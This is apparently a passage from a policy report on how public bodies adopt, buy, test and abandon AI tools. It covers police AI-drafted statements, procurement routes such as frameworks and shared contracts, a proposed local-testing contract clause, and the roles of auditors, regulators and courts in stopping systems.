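Fenning nevertheless concludes that note-taking tools save significant time, because the drafts are usually "good enough" and staff can easily review them. This is plausible for meeting minutes. The evidence comes from interviews and from case studies that councils and other organisations chose to publish, so it is probably too favourable. Suppose 40 councils try a tool and ten save time. If all ten publish a case study but only three of the other 30 do, ten of the 13 published cases (77%) will be successes, although only a quarter of the councils benefited.

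Doctors are perhaps the closest comparison, since they also write up conversations about sensitive matters. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, cites a 2026 study in which AI note-taking saved clinicians about 13 minutes (less than 3%) for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and did not reduce their after-hours work. The clinicians had volunteered, so they were probably keener on the tool than most.

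Saving time does not necessarily save money. Fenning found that councils cut costs only where they could stop paying an outside supplier, such as a translation service, and found no evidence of an effect on the number of council jobs.

Social work notes are a harder case than minutes because a false statement in a child's file may influence decisions for years. Fenning warns that careful human supervision remains essential, which can make a tool impractical where supervision costs too much or errors are too serious. A council therefore saves more time if it checks the notes less, but it should check child protection notes the most.

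Weak evidence has slowed adoption a little, since councils find it hard to justify spending on tools with no proven benefit. But suppliers also add AI features to products that councils already use, and some staff use unapproved tools, neither of which requires a council to justify spending.

### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire police tried a tool called ADA to draft witness statements from victims of domestic abuse. Victims whose cases are not urgent can speak to an officer by video, and ADA turned the audio into a statement within two or three minutes. The officer then checked the draft and agreed a final version with the victim, who signed it.

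Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, of the Open University, evaluated the pilot independently and reported in March 2025. The drafts had few spelling or grammar mistakes but told the story of an incident badly. They also contained small omissions and errors, and the software had invented some of the errors. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words, but the tool wrote in a mainly academic style and used words that witnesses normally would not. It helped officers who struggled to write statements, but experienced officers wrote better ones without it. Extra checking cancelled out some of the time saved, and according to Adams, the evaluation found that each incident took 18.5 minutes longer.

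The evaluators advised that a second version should do better, and it was ready for its first trials by the time they reported. Evaluators of text-writing tools often face this problem, because a supplier can say that a poor result concerns an old version. A force that had kept the recordings and statements from the pilot could run the new version on the same cases and compare the results within days.

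### The national centre's instruction to pause

IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (June 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that several forces had started using commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them. Alex Murray, interim director of the new national centre PoliceAI, had told forces to stop.

IBTimes UK described this as an order to forces across England and Wales. VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* reports more narrowly that Murray confirmed PoliceAI had intervened "in some cases", where forces were using AI to turn interviews into court statements and to prepare disclosure documents. These documents tell the defence what material investigators hold. The forces involved were to stop until proper assessments and safeguards were complete. Murray did not rule out AI for other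 police work, such as searching CCTV footage.

Police already knew how such errors could spread. In 2025 West Midlands Police supported a proposed ban on football supporters with information from Microsoft's Copilot, some of which concerned a match that had never taken place. A detective in Derbyshire is also alleged to have used AI to produce evidential material. That investigation was continuing in August, and prosecutors had brought no charges (Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026)). In October a Welsh news site reprinted this article, by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, so the October report does not describe a second pause.

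PoliceAI does not appear to have the power to enforce its instruction. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), published a day after the press reports, states that chief officers decide when and how their forces use AI. PoliceAI gives them evidence and advice but does not rule on whether using a tool is ethical. It still has influence because it can help forces with set-up costs and works on national purchases. None of the press accounts names the forces that Murray contacted or establishes whether they stopped.

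Police forces differ in how they use AI. Cleveland Police said in February that they did not use it to transcribe witness statements (Cleveland Police, 2026). Essex Police were testing Draft One in June, but only on material from their own officers. Essex Data Ethics Committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026) record that the committee wanted further targeted testing before the force used Draft One for victims' or witnesses' statements.

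On 25 August the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) set out a more general rule that officers must not use Copilot to create, edit or review evidential material without specific approval under the relevant governance arrangements. The rule is clearer than the June instruction and has no end date, but a force might still approve such a use. Copilot is already available to every force through a national Microsoft agreement, and the course that teaches the rule takes about ten minutes.

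The Court of Appeal went further in September, in *R v Gibson*. An officer had given Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The court called this "deplorable". It held that no officer should prepare a witness statement this way and that no criminal case should rely on one prepared like this. The sentence stood because the sentencing judge had used only facts that the victim had actually described.

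Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, argue that the judges objected to the officer's corruption of the evidence, not to AI itself. On that reading, the judgment does not prohibit a tool like Hertfordshire's, where the witness checks a draft of their own account. But it gives every force reason for caution, because a conviction or sentence that depended on such a statement would be open to appeal.

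### How quickly each brake took effect

| Brake | Date | Stage of adoption | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester trial | September 2024 | Five months after Draft One's launch | Manchester dropped the tool |
| King County's refusal | September 2024 | Five months after launch | Covers one county's prosecutions |
| Anchorage trial | November 2024 | Seven months after launch, before any purchase | Anchorage did not buy the tool |
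| California's law | By 2026 | Within about two years of launch | Requires labels and saved drafts |
| PoliceAI's instruction | June 2026 | After several forces had started | Some forces told to stop |
| Essex ethics committee's advice | June 2026 | Before use on witness statements | Calls for more testing first |
| *R v Gibson* | September 2026 | After prosecutors had used the statement in court | Applies to criminal cases across England and Wales |

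Local agencies were the quickest to slow the spread of these tools. Manchester and Anchorage each found within months that the tool did not save them time, and could drop it before officers came to depend on it. But other agencies did not have to act on those findings. Bodies with wider authority acted later, once the tools were in use, and mostly set conditions for using them.

Unlike most national bodies, PoliceAI stepped in before a tool had become routine everywhere. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, cites a researchers' map of more than 70 AI tools in use across forces in England and Wales, and PoliceAI has about 50 staff to test tools, roll them out and train officers. The law reform charity JUSTICE, in *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing*, calls for a body with the power to set binding technical rules for every force.

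The centre is also due to deliver its own tools. NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* (2026) announced software to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027. A randomised trial like Manchester's, which took only a few months, would fit that timetable. The police chiefs promise rigorous testing in the announcement but do not say what result would delay the rollout.

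## Procurement rules and shared contracts

Many police departments added AI report-writing to cameras they already had, and some tried it for free. Neither route involves a tender, the stage at which most proposals for controlling public-sector AI would apply. How a public body acquires a tool determines whether officials have a chance to make the supplier prove that it works before staff start using it.

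### Six routes to a tool

In an open tender, a public body publishes its requirements, suppliers bid and staff score the bids. In a direct award, it gives the contract to one supplier without competition, as Illinois did with Rapid Safety Feedback. Under a framework agreement, one body negotiates terms and many others can order without a full tender. A body can also join a contract that another body negotiated for itself, which American officials call piggybacking. Finally, a body can get a tool without buying it, through a free trial or as a new feature in software it already owns.

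| Route | When someone could ask for proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open tender | When staff write the requirements, score the bids and agree the contract | Staff may not know what a good answer looks like |
| Direct award | Before signing | No rival bid to compare |
| Framework agreement | When the lead body admits suppliers, and when each member orders | Each may assume the other has checked |
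| Joining another body's contract | When the first body buys, and before the second one joins | The terms are usually fixed, and any proof concerns the first body's cases |
| Free trial | During the trial, before anyone pays | Staff may already be using the tool on real cases |
| Added feature | At renewal, unless the contract requires notice | Nobody has to ask before staff start using it |

A free trial can be the best of these routes, because a public body can test the tool on its own cases before paying, as police in Anchorage did with Draft One. But with some free tools, officials never have to decide whether to pay. The data company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Officials have the least opportunity to assess a tool when it is added as a feature to an existing contract, since the next renewal may be years away. The Federation of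 American Scientists notes that some contracts run for a decade or more.

### AI that never reaches a tender

The best evidence on how often these routes bypass a tender comes from interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), presented at a conference in 2025, concluded that cities most often acquire AI outside formal tenders, through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations and other governments' contracts. The researchers gave no percentage, and 19 interviews could not have produced a reliable one. They found the cities through personal contacts, and the sample leaned towards large ones. In some cities, nobody could have supplied a count. One employee believed their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues knew it had.

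Cities let staff make small purchases without review because they treat price as a rough guide to risk. But a scoring tool can be risky even when it is inexpensive. Manchester paid only £14,000 a year for one that scored benefit claims.

Even in formal purchases, some suppliers refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups. A privacy specialist who did get performance figures asked, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could try a paywalled product, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. In some cities the staff who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase, so many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards.

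Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), the same research team's guide for local governments, gives the example of Tempe, Arizona, where IT staff must review every AI acquisition. The guide also advises cities to require suppliers to give notice of new AI features and let customers opt out. That would give cities a chance to ask for proof when suppliers add AI features, the only route without such a chance.

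### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023 staff in San José, California, found that suppliers were reluctant to answer questions about privacy and data use. Officials elsewhere had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met that November, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. By April 2026 the GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, and San José's council had voted to make it an independent non-profit (Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*).

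The GovAI Coalition's main tools are a fact sheet for suppliers and a set of standard contract terms. The *FactSheet for AI Systems* includes a question on whether "the vendors or an independent party" have studied the system's accuracy or bias, so a supplier can truthfully answer yes based only on its own study. It does not include a question on whether anyone has tested the tool on the buyer's records.

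The Coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate. Some suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they had built their product on another company's model and could not describe its training data. Others feared that competitors would read their answers. Kuehnert and colleagues concluded that the form works better as a conversation starter than as an assessment, and advised the Coalition not to certify products on the answers alone.

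The standard terms have more force because a city can make them binding by attaching them to a contract. They contain ten provisions, including ones on performance, bias, human oversight and auditing (GovAI Coalition, *A Guide to Our Deliverables*, 2024). Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to adopt only the provisions that mattered most to them. Cities usually accept the supplier's terms for purchases below a cost threshold, and often don't renegotiate when they join another city's contract, so the provisions seldom apply to those purchases.

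The Coalition aimed to collect 100 fact sheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. In August 2025 it reported more than 50 fact sheets and more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts that members had submitted for others to use (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Members were sharing contracts faster than suppliers were disclosing how their products perform. Shared contracts could spread safeguards if the first buyer had included them, but otherwise they make it easier for the next agency to skip the stage at which it would have added them.

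No published case appears to credit the Coalition with a refused purchase or a changed product. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* lists four proposals that the city rejected on privacy or security grounds, including cameras to track homeless people and a company's offer of $10,000 to let it put tracking bands on schoolchildren. The city does not connect any of these rejections with the Coalition. Johnson and colleagues describe one refusal that concerned accuracy. A supplier told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and the director declined to buy, applying the city's own policy, which required a review. The Coalition's templates may have influenced such policies, and some suppliers may have avoided buyers who ask for the form, but neither effect would leave a record.

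The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires staff to review an AI system before buying it and to stop using one that "ceases to provide a positive outcome". The policy sets no test for a positive outcome, so the decision depends on staff judgement, and a tool that nobody evaluates could stay in use indefinitely.

### Bavaria's contract with Palantir

Bavaria's police wanted a platform, called VeRA, that could search several of their databases at once. After a Europe-wide tender, the state chose Palantir in March 2022 as the only company that met its criteria, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2022). One criterion was a valid reference customer, which Palantir could provide, according to a document from the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament. Buyers commonly require a reference customer to keep out untried suppliers, but a reference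 shows only that someone else has bought from the company, and the requirement favours products that are already spreading.

Bavaria's contract lets the federal government and every other state's police order the platform without running a costly tender of their own, though each decides for itself whether to do so (a second document of the Bayerischer Landtag). Baden-Württemberg's government decided on 23 September 2024 to introduce such a platform, and on 18 October the state's interior ministry told its police technology office to use Bavaria's contract (Landtag Baden-Württemberg, the state's parliament). Bavaria, the first user, was then less than seven weeks into its own pilot, which ran from 2 September to 24 December (heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police*). A few years earlier, Baden-Württemberg had commissioned an independent evaluation of the burglary-prediction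 software PRECOBS before deciding whether to extend it.

According to heise online's *Palantir*, Bavarian police used the platform almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, including for property crimes. With so few cases, an independent reviewer could read them all and judge whether the platform found anything that separate searches would have missed. The next state to consider the platform would learn far more from that review than from the number of uses.

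The open contract made buying quicker for states that had already decided to buy, but it did not settle the political argument in the others. In July 2023 the federal interior minister, Nancy Faeser, barred the federal police forces from introducing the platform. According to the detectives' union BDK, all 16 states had said it was urgently needed (*Frau Faeser gefährdet die Auswerte- und Analysekompetenz der deutschen Polizei!*, 2023). In March 2025 the Federal Council, which represents the states, called for its use nationwide as an interim solution. Several states then objected, and Hamburg wanted a European product instead, heise online reported.

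Ordering through Bavaria may also have weakened competition. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said in April 2025 that there was currently no competitive alternative (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Herrmann*, 2025). Each state that orders this way doesn't hold its own tender, where an alternative might appear.

In February 2023, between Bavaria's purchase and Baden-Württemberg's decision, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg violated people's right to control information about themselves, because they let police run automated analyses of stored data without strong enough grounds. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. States may still allow such analysis for serious and sufficiently concrete dangers, or more widely if the law tightly limits the data and methods.

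After the ruling, a state needed a suitable law before its police could use the platform fully. But the case concerned police powers, not purchasing, so Bavaria's contract stayed open to other states. A state could order the software before passing the law, and the ruling did not require it to test whether the platform helped.

### What British buyers have to check

British councils can order software through national framework agreements. On G-Cloud, a large framework for cloud software, suppliers write their own service descriptions, and a council can buy a service without holding a further competition. Suppliers answer questions before joining, including about their finances, legal record and security. These checks help protect councils from insolvent or careless companies, but they don't include testing a risk score on any council's records.

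Many scoring tools cost too little to need a full tender. The threshold for councils is a little over £200,000, and Manchester could have paid for its benefits software for ten years without reaching it. The Procurement Act 2023 normally requires at least three performance indicators, but only in contracts worth more than £5 million. Gedling saved £15,805 a year by giving up risk-based verification, and a contract at that price would total about £158,000 over ten years. Even in a large contract, the indicators could cover system availability and how quickly the supplier answers the phone, without measuring whether the scores are accurate.

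The government also has a form for describing algorithmic tools to the public, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central departments must publish these records, while councils are only advised to. The form has space for a tool's performance, but a record normally appears once the tool is being piloted or used, too late to influence the body that bought it.

A compulsory register of AI tools could help the next buyer. It would have spared Big Brother Watch most of its information requests about benefit scoring, and any council could have consulted it. But it would have to include test results, which the Dutch register's entry for Amsterdam's abandoned fraud model lacks. Ministers want a single national buyer for police technology, but councils would go on buying separately.

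### A clause requiring a local test

Several model contracts already cover AI, but they tend not to specify how a tool should be tested. The European Union's model clauses do not cover acceptance or payment, according to JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*. Their light version, which seems likely to apply to most purchases, has no default terms on audit or corrective action (Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*). The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026) recommends that agencies require evidence of bias testing but lets each choose its own fairness measure. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics has reviewers tick one box if the supplier has provided performance results and another if these are adequate for the state's use.

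The closest precedent is a draft clause for American federal contracts. One version, described in Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), would let the government test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, and end the contract if the system failed to meet the government's principles on "unbiased AI". The civil liberties group EPIC (2026) and others objected in August that a revised draft still didn't define those principles clearly. Without clear definitions, suppliers can't prepare for the tests and buyers may struggle to defend the results.

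A clause for a scoring tool could avoid this problem by fixing the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the results:

1. Before staff use the tool on live cases, a tester appointed by the Authority will run it on at least 1,000 of the Authority's closed cases. The Supplier must not have used these cases to build the tool and must not see their outcomes. The tester must have no financial interest in the Supplier and must not report to the officials who chose the tool.
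2. The tool passes if at least 40% of the cases it flags are real, and if it finds more real cases than the Authority's current method does when both flag the same number. Before the test, the Authority will also set a limit on how far the share of people wrongly flagged may differ between named groups.
3. The Authority will pay no licence fee until the tool passes. If the tool fails, or the Supplier refuses access, the Authority may end the contract immediately without charge.
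4. The Authority may repeat the test every year and after any substantial change to the model, with the same right to leave. The Supplier will not switch on new AI features without the Authority's written consent.
5. Any public body that joins this contract has the same rights for its own cases. The Authority may publish all test results.

The 40% is an example, and the figure should be higher where a flag leads to a home visit. In benefits work, the closed cases should include claims that staff picked at random to investigate. Otherwise, the tool will score well for repeating old suspicions. For a tool that drafts reports, the pass mark would be a maximum number of serious errors per 100 drafts, found by checking the drafts against the recordings.

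Small public bodies would find the test hard to run reliably. The table shows the chance that a tool flagging 10% of cases reaches the 40% mark if 50% of its flags are right in the long run, and if only 30% are.

| Closed cases | Cases flagged | Good tool passes (50% right) | Poor tool passes (30% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 83% | 35% |
| 300 | 30 | 90% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 98% | 2% |

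With 1,000 cases the test separates the two tools well, but with 100 it would let through about one poor tool in three. Ten small councils could pool 100 cases each to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and each could work out its own precision from its local base rate. This would be less exact than a local test, because councils record cases differently, but better than the supplier's figure. If a tool predicts something as rare as a child's death, even a large county may have too few cases. The supplier can't have shown that the tool works there either, so the county should ask for a score that predicts a more common outcome.

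Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to testing than suppliers suggest. One supplier told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that competitors can use freedom of information requests to get whatever a supplier gives to a government. But a tester doesn't need the tool's formula. The supplier can run the tool on its own computers and return a score for each case, while the tester keeps the outcomes. Publishing the results might embarrass the supplier, but it would do little to help a competitor copy the product.

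The cost of testing is a more serious problem for a small contract. If an analyst needed six weeks to extract and link the records, at a cost of £8,000, the test would cost more than half of what Manchester paid for a year's software. The council would recover the money in the first year if the test led it to drop a useless tool, but it would gain less from confirming that a tool worked. The body that runs a framework could pay for one thorough test to find faults that would affect every buyer, such as a badly chosen proxy, and leave each member to run a smaller check on its own cases.

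Suppliers may also refuse such terms. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, warned that burdensome terms in the federal draft could drive companies out of the market. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises buyers that unrealistic demands can make negotiations fail. Large companies can afford repeated tests more easily than small ones, so the clause might reduce competition. Losing a supplier that refuses all testing matters less, but a single council has little power to insist on it. A supplier that refused Manchester's terms would have lost £14,000 a year, while one that refused the same terms in a national framework would lose access to every council that buys through the framework.

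## What ended 61 cancelled systems, and the part played by auditors and regulators

Few of the public bodies in the earlier cases tested a tool before they signed for it, so staff had already begun using most of the tools that were later dropped. The widest study of paused and cancelled systems comes from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab. Between February and September 2020, Redden and colleagues asked experts in several countries about automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and searched press reports and official documents for them. They found 61: 33 in North America, 21 in Europe (ten of them British) and seven in Australia and New Zealand. For 12 case studies they also collected documents and interviewed 23 people. More than half of the 61 systems were in policing and law, 12 were in welfare and benefits fraud, and five were in child protection.

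| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Withdrawal by the company | 3 |
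| Other | 5 |

The factors overlap and total 147, or about 2.4 per system. Nine of the 19 legal actions were votes by city councils to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were court challenges, of which eight succeeded, so courts ruled against about one system in eight. The 12 critical reviews came from inspectors general, attorneys general, privacy commissioners, parliamentary committees, a Belgian police supervisor and the Polish audit office. Almost all of these reviews coincided with critical press coverage, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this study.

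Of the 61 cancelled systems, 31 were already in use when public bodies stopped them, and 18 of those 31 were stopped after a government review or legal challenge. Redden and colleagues take the other 30 cancellations as a sign of careful government. But 18 of those 30 were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and some of the police forces concerned may already have tried the technology. Excluding the bans and moratoriums, 31 of 43 systems (72%) were in use when they ended.

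### Missing cancellations and missing survivors

The list includes only publicised cancellations. Sixteen entries are agencies that stopped or banned facial recognition, and another records the face-search company Clearview AI withdrawing from Canada. That leaves 15 entries for everything else in policing and law, yet PredPol alone lost 20 American agencies between 2018 and 2020. Some entries may cover several agencies, but the study must have missed many quiet departures. It probably also overstates the role of journalists, since press reports were one of its sources.

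There is also no comparison group of systems that survived. Suppose 1,000 similar systems existed, 61 of them ended, and journalists had investigated 24 of the 61.

| Share of surviving systems that journalists investigated | Chance of cancellation after an investigation | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 4% |
| 39% | 6% | 6% |

The study's figures are consistent with an investigation making cancellation more than eight times as likely, as in the top row, or making no difference, as in the bottom row.

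A cancellation may not slow a tool's spread, even when it is well explained. Illinois's child-protection software is one of the 61 cancelled systems, yet Indiana began using the same software a month after Illinois dropped it.

No newer count of cancellations appears to exist. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. An entry such as *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) records that one body suspended a tool, but not how many others use something similar. A proper count would need a record of what public bodies had adopted, but when Worthy, Horvath and colleagues mapped AI use in London's 32 boroughs, they found only four in the national transparency register.

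### Four kinds of overseer

| Overseer | What prompts it to look | Does it examine accuracy? | Can it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Its own choice of subject | Mostly whether the body has checked | No |
| Service inspectorate | Its inspection cycle, a minister's request or a scandal | Occasionally | Usually not |
| Data protection authority | A complaint, press reports or a request for permission | Mainly whether the use of data is lawful | Yes |
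| Court | A lawsuit | Rarely | Yes |

### Audit offices

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit advised the government to publish concrete quality requirements for algorithms. The Court then drew up its own framework and applied it in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose algorithms that were in use at the time, each from a different organisation, partly for their impact on citizens and the risk of careless use. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

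The faults the auditors highlighted were mostly missing controls. The office responsible for identity data could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. It had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts crime in squares of 125 by 125 metres. These findings show whether an organisation had looked for errors, but not how many errors its algorithm made.

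The auditors could only make recommendations. The junior minister for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings, but the Algorithm Register still listed the police system as in use in June 2024. According to the register's entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the police phased it out from December 2025 after their own evaluation. That was three and a half years after the audit and ten years after they started using it. The entry doesn't give the evaluation's results.

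The same police force dropped another tool much faster. Its RTI-G algorithm predicted whether a named person would become violent, and the police had used it since 2015 without evaluating whether it worked, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*. After questions from the investigative platform Follow the Money in August 2023, the police withdrew it immediately and promised a quality review of all their algorithms (NL Times (2023)). That promise may have led to the evaluation that ended the crime forecasts. The comparison is a little unfair to the auditors, because the police already doubted that RTI-G was useful, and a risk score for a named person is harder to defend than a crime forecast for an area.

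The Court of Audit also pointed out that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank switched off one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse. This is a good reason to measure what a tool contributes before dropping it, although few public bodies do.

Auditors can examine only a small fraction of the tools in use. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5% were in the public register. At nine systems per audit, covering them all would take 49 audits. At the municipal level, Rotterdam suspended its fraud model within months of its own auditors' report, but the interior minister later declined to order a national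 investigation of local algorithms, partly because municipalities were responsible for them, as the magazine Compact reported.

### Inspectorates

In England, the police inspectorate examines how effective, efficient and legitimate forces are, and Ofsted examines how well councils help and protect children. Both publish judgements and recommendations, but neither licenses software or can order a public body to stop using it. Ofsted has some indirect influence, because ministers can intervene in a council that it rates inadequate.

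Inspectors read samples of case files, so they might notice that a score was sending social workers to the wrong families. They are less likely to notice children a tool missed, who may have no file. Inspectors can also be called in late. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to look into the biased face-search tool more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias.

Dutch justice ministry inspectors tested the calculations in OxRec, one of the probation service's algorithms. The service used algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether suspects and offenders would reoffend, and judges used its reports in sentencing and decisions on early release. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that OxRec's formulas for suspects and for convicted people had been swapped since 2018. The inspectors also found that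 OxRec didn't take proper account of drug use, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid calculated in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that about a quarter of recommendations misjudged the risk, while DutchNews.nl puts the error rate at 20%. If those rates applied to all 44,000 cases, the service misjudged roughly 9,000 to 11,000 a year, mostly by rating the risk too low.

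Staff could have found the swapped formulas without any data on reoffending, by inventing ten offenders, working out their scores by hand and comparing them with the software's. Researchers had warned the ministry about the algorithm in 2020, but their concern was that its use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. The inspectors examined it as part of a wider study of government algorithms that followed the childcare benefits scandal. The service suspended the algorithms when the findings came out in February 2026, about eight years after the errors began.

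### Data protection authorities

Almost every tool that scores people uses personal data, so a data protection authority can usually order a public body to stop using one. But the authority mainly assesses whether the use of the data is lawful. In 2019 Denmark passed a law allowing job centres to use a tool that predicts long-term unemployment, without telling the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, about the tool. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Denmark*, Datatilsynet reopened its assessment and concluded that the plans were lawful. It suggested only that someone check later whether the model was still relevant.

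These authorities often finish without giving an order. The British regulator ended its 18-month inquiry into benefit scoring by giving councils advice. Sweden's social insurance agency had used a machine-learning system since 2013 to choose whom to investigate, and stopped using it while the Swedish authority was inspecting it. The authority closed the case in November 2025 because the risks had ceased, Computer Weekly reported. The inspection may well have ended the system, but the case closed without a ruling that could warn other agencies.

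A regulator can reach many users at once by acting on the supplier. After press reports that Canadian police were using Clearview AI, Canada's privacy commissioners opened a joint investigation in February 2020. By July the company had told them it would stop offering its service in Canada.

A Danish case over Google's school software shows how a regulator can reach many buyers, although it did not concern AI. In 2021 the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, ordered the municipality of Elsinore to assess the software's risks, and in July 2022 it banned the municipality from using the software (EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022)). The municipalities' association then submitted documents on behalf of 53 municipalities, and Datatilsynet ordered those municipalities to bring their use of data into line with the rules (Datatilsynet (2024)).

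In January 2026 the regulator seriously criticised 51 municipalities. According to Lov&Data's *Nytt om personvern* (2026), it held that a public body cannot lawfully buy and use a product that processes personal data unless the body can establish what that processing involves. The same principle would cause problems for a council whose supplier keeps its risk score secret. But the regulator took more than four years to extend its action from one municipality to 51, and the principle does not require anyone to show that the product works.

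### The Gladsaxe model

Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to find young children at risk before anyone reported a concern. Its employment office might know that a long-term unemployed woman was pregnant, but had no way to tell child protection staff. The proposed model would combine records from different departments and give each family a points score. According to AlgorithmWatch, a parent's mental illness would add 3,000 points, a missed medical appointment 1,000, unemployment 500 and a missed dental appointment 300.

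The municipality needed an exemption from privacy law to combine the records without consent, and in October 2017 it applied for one with two other municipalities. Ratner and Schrøder report in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services* that the ministry refused because it liked the idea and wanted to change the law for every municipality instead. One of the project's data scientists was surprised that officials didn't want to test the model in one place first. If the plan had succeeded, all 98 Danish municipalities could have used a model that nobody had validated.

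In March 2018 the government included the idea in its plan for what it called "ghettos", and newspapers began to write about surveillance of families. Several parties withdrew their support. In December, a thief stole a computer holding unencrypted data on about 20,000 Gladsaxe residents, and the government shelved the proposal that month.

Accounts differ on the regulator's part. AlgorithmWatch reports that Gladsaxe kept developing the algorithm, and that work stopped in 2019 after the press had criticised it and the data protection authority had denied permission. Ratner and Schrøder, like Redden and colleagues, attribute the end to public and political opposition. Both accounts could be right, if that opposition ended the national plan and the regulator ended what remained of the local plan. The €14,000 fine recorded in Enforcement Tracker's *Gladsaxe Municipality* was for the stolen computer,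 not the model.

Whoever deserves credit for the cancellation, the need for legal permission delayed the model long enough for opponents to organise. Critics have mostly noticed other child-protection tools only after staff were using them. Nobody had tested the model, so the cancellation did not show whether it would have worked.

Gladsaxe also changed what other Danish developers tried to do. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build such models between 2017 and 2022, none of which went fully into use. Two municipalities that began in 2019 avoided Gladsaxe's approach. One built a program that only searched an inbox for urgent reports about children. The other ran its model in the background and showed staff the results after they had made their own decisions. An evaluation found that the model's accuracy was rather low, so it stayed in the background.

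In the fourth project, university researchers developed a tool that scored reports about children to support caseworkers' decisions. The state attorney twice advised that the researchers could lawfully test it on real cases, but they abandoned that test because they doubted the legal basis and expected more criticism. Outside auditors later obtained part of the algorithm through a freedom of information request and reported in *Failing Our Youngest* that it gave inconsistent scores and discriminated by age.

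Not all public services were this cautious. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that the Danish benefits agency used about 60 algorithms. A review of Danish public-sector AI pilots, cited by Kücüksu and Olsen, found that legal uncertainty was the second most common obstacle, after data problems. The projects that went into operation tended to be legally simpler and use less sensitive data. Legal doubt therefore slows the tools that most affect people's rights, whether or not they are accurate.

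### Courts

A court acts only when someone sues, and people can sue only if they know that a system has affected them. Lawsuits are therefore more likely against systems that send people bills than against those that use hidden scores to decide, for example, who gets an extra home visit. Australia's "robodebt" scheme sent thousands of welfare recipients incorrect demands for repayment, and ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews and press coverage. For about two years, Michigan used an automated system to accuse unemployed people of fraud. A federal lawsuit and pressure from the federal government helped to end the practice. The state's auditors published their report in 2016, after the automated accusations had stopped.

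Judges have usually ruled on rights and procedure. The successful cases that Redden and colleagues found include one brought by Houston teachers, who could not properly challenge the scores that rated their work. Another was against facial recognition in French high schools, which broke European data protection law. In the SyRI case, Dutch judges struck down a fraud detection system without deciding whether it worked. The judges in Bridges, a case on live facial recognition, came closest to requiring a test when they held that the police should have taken reasonable steps to check for bias.

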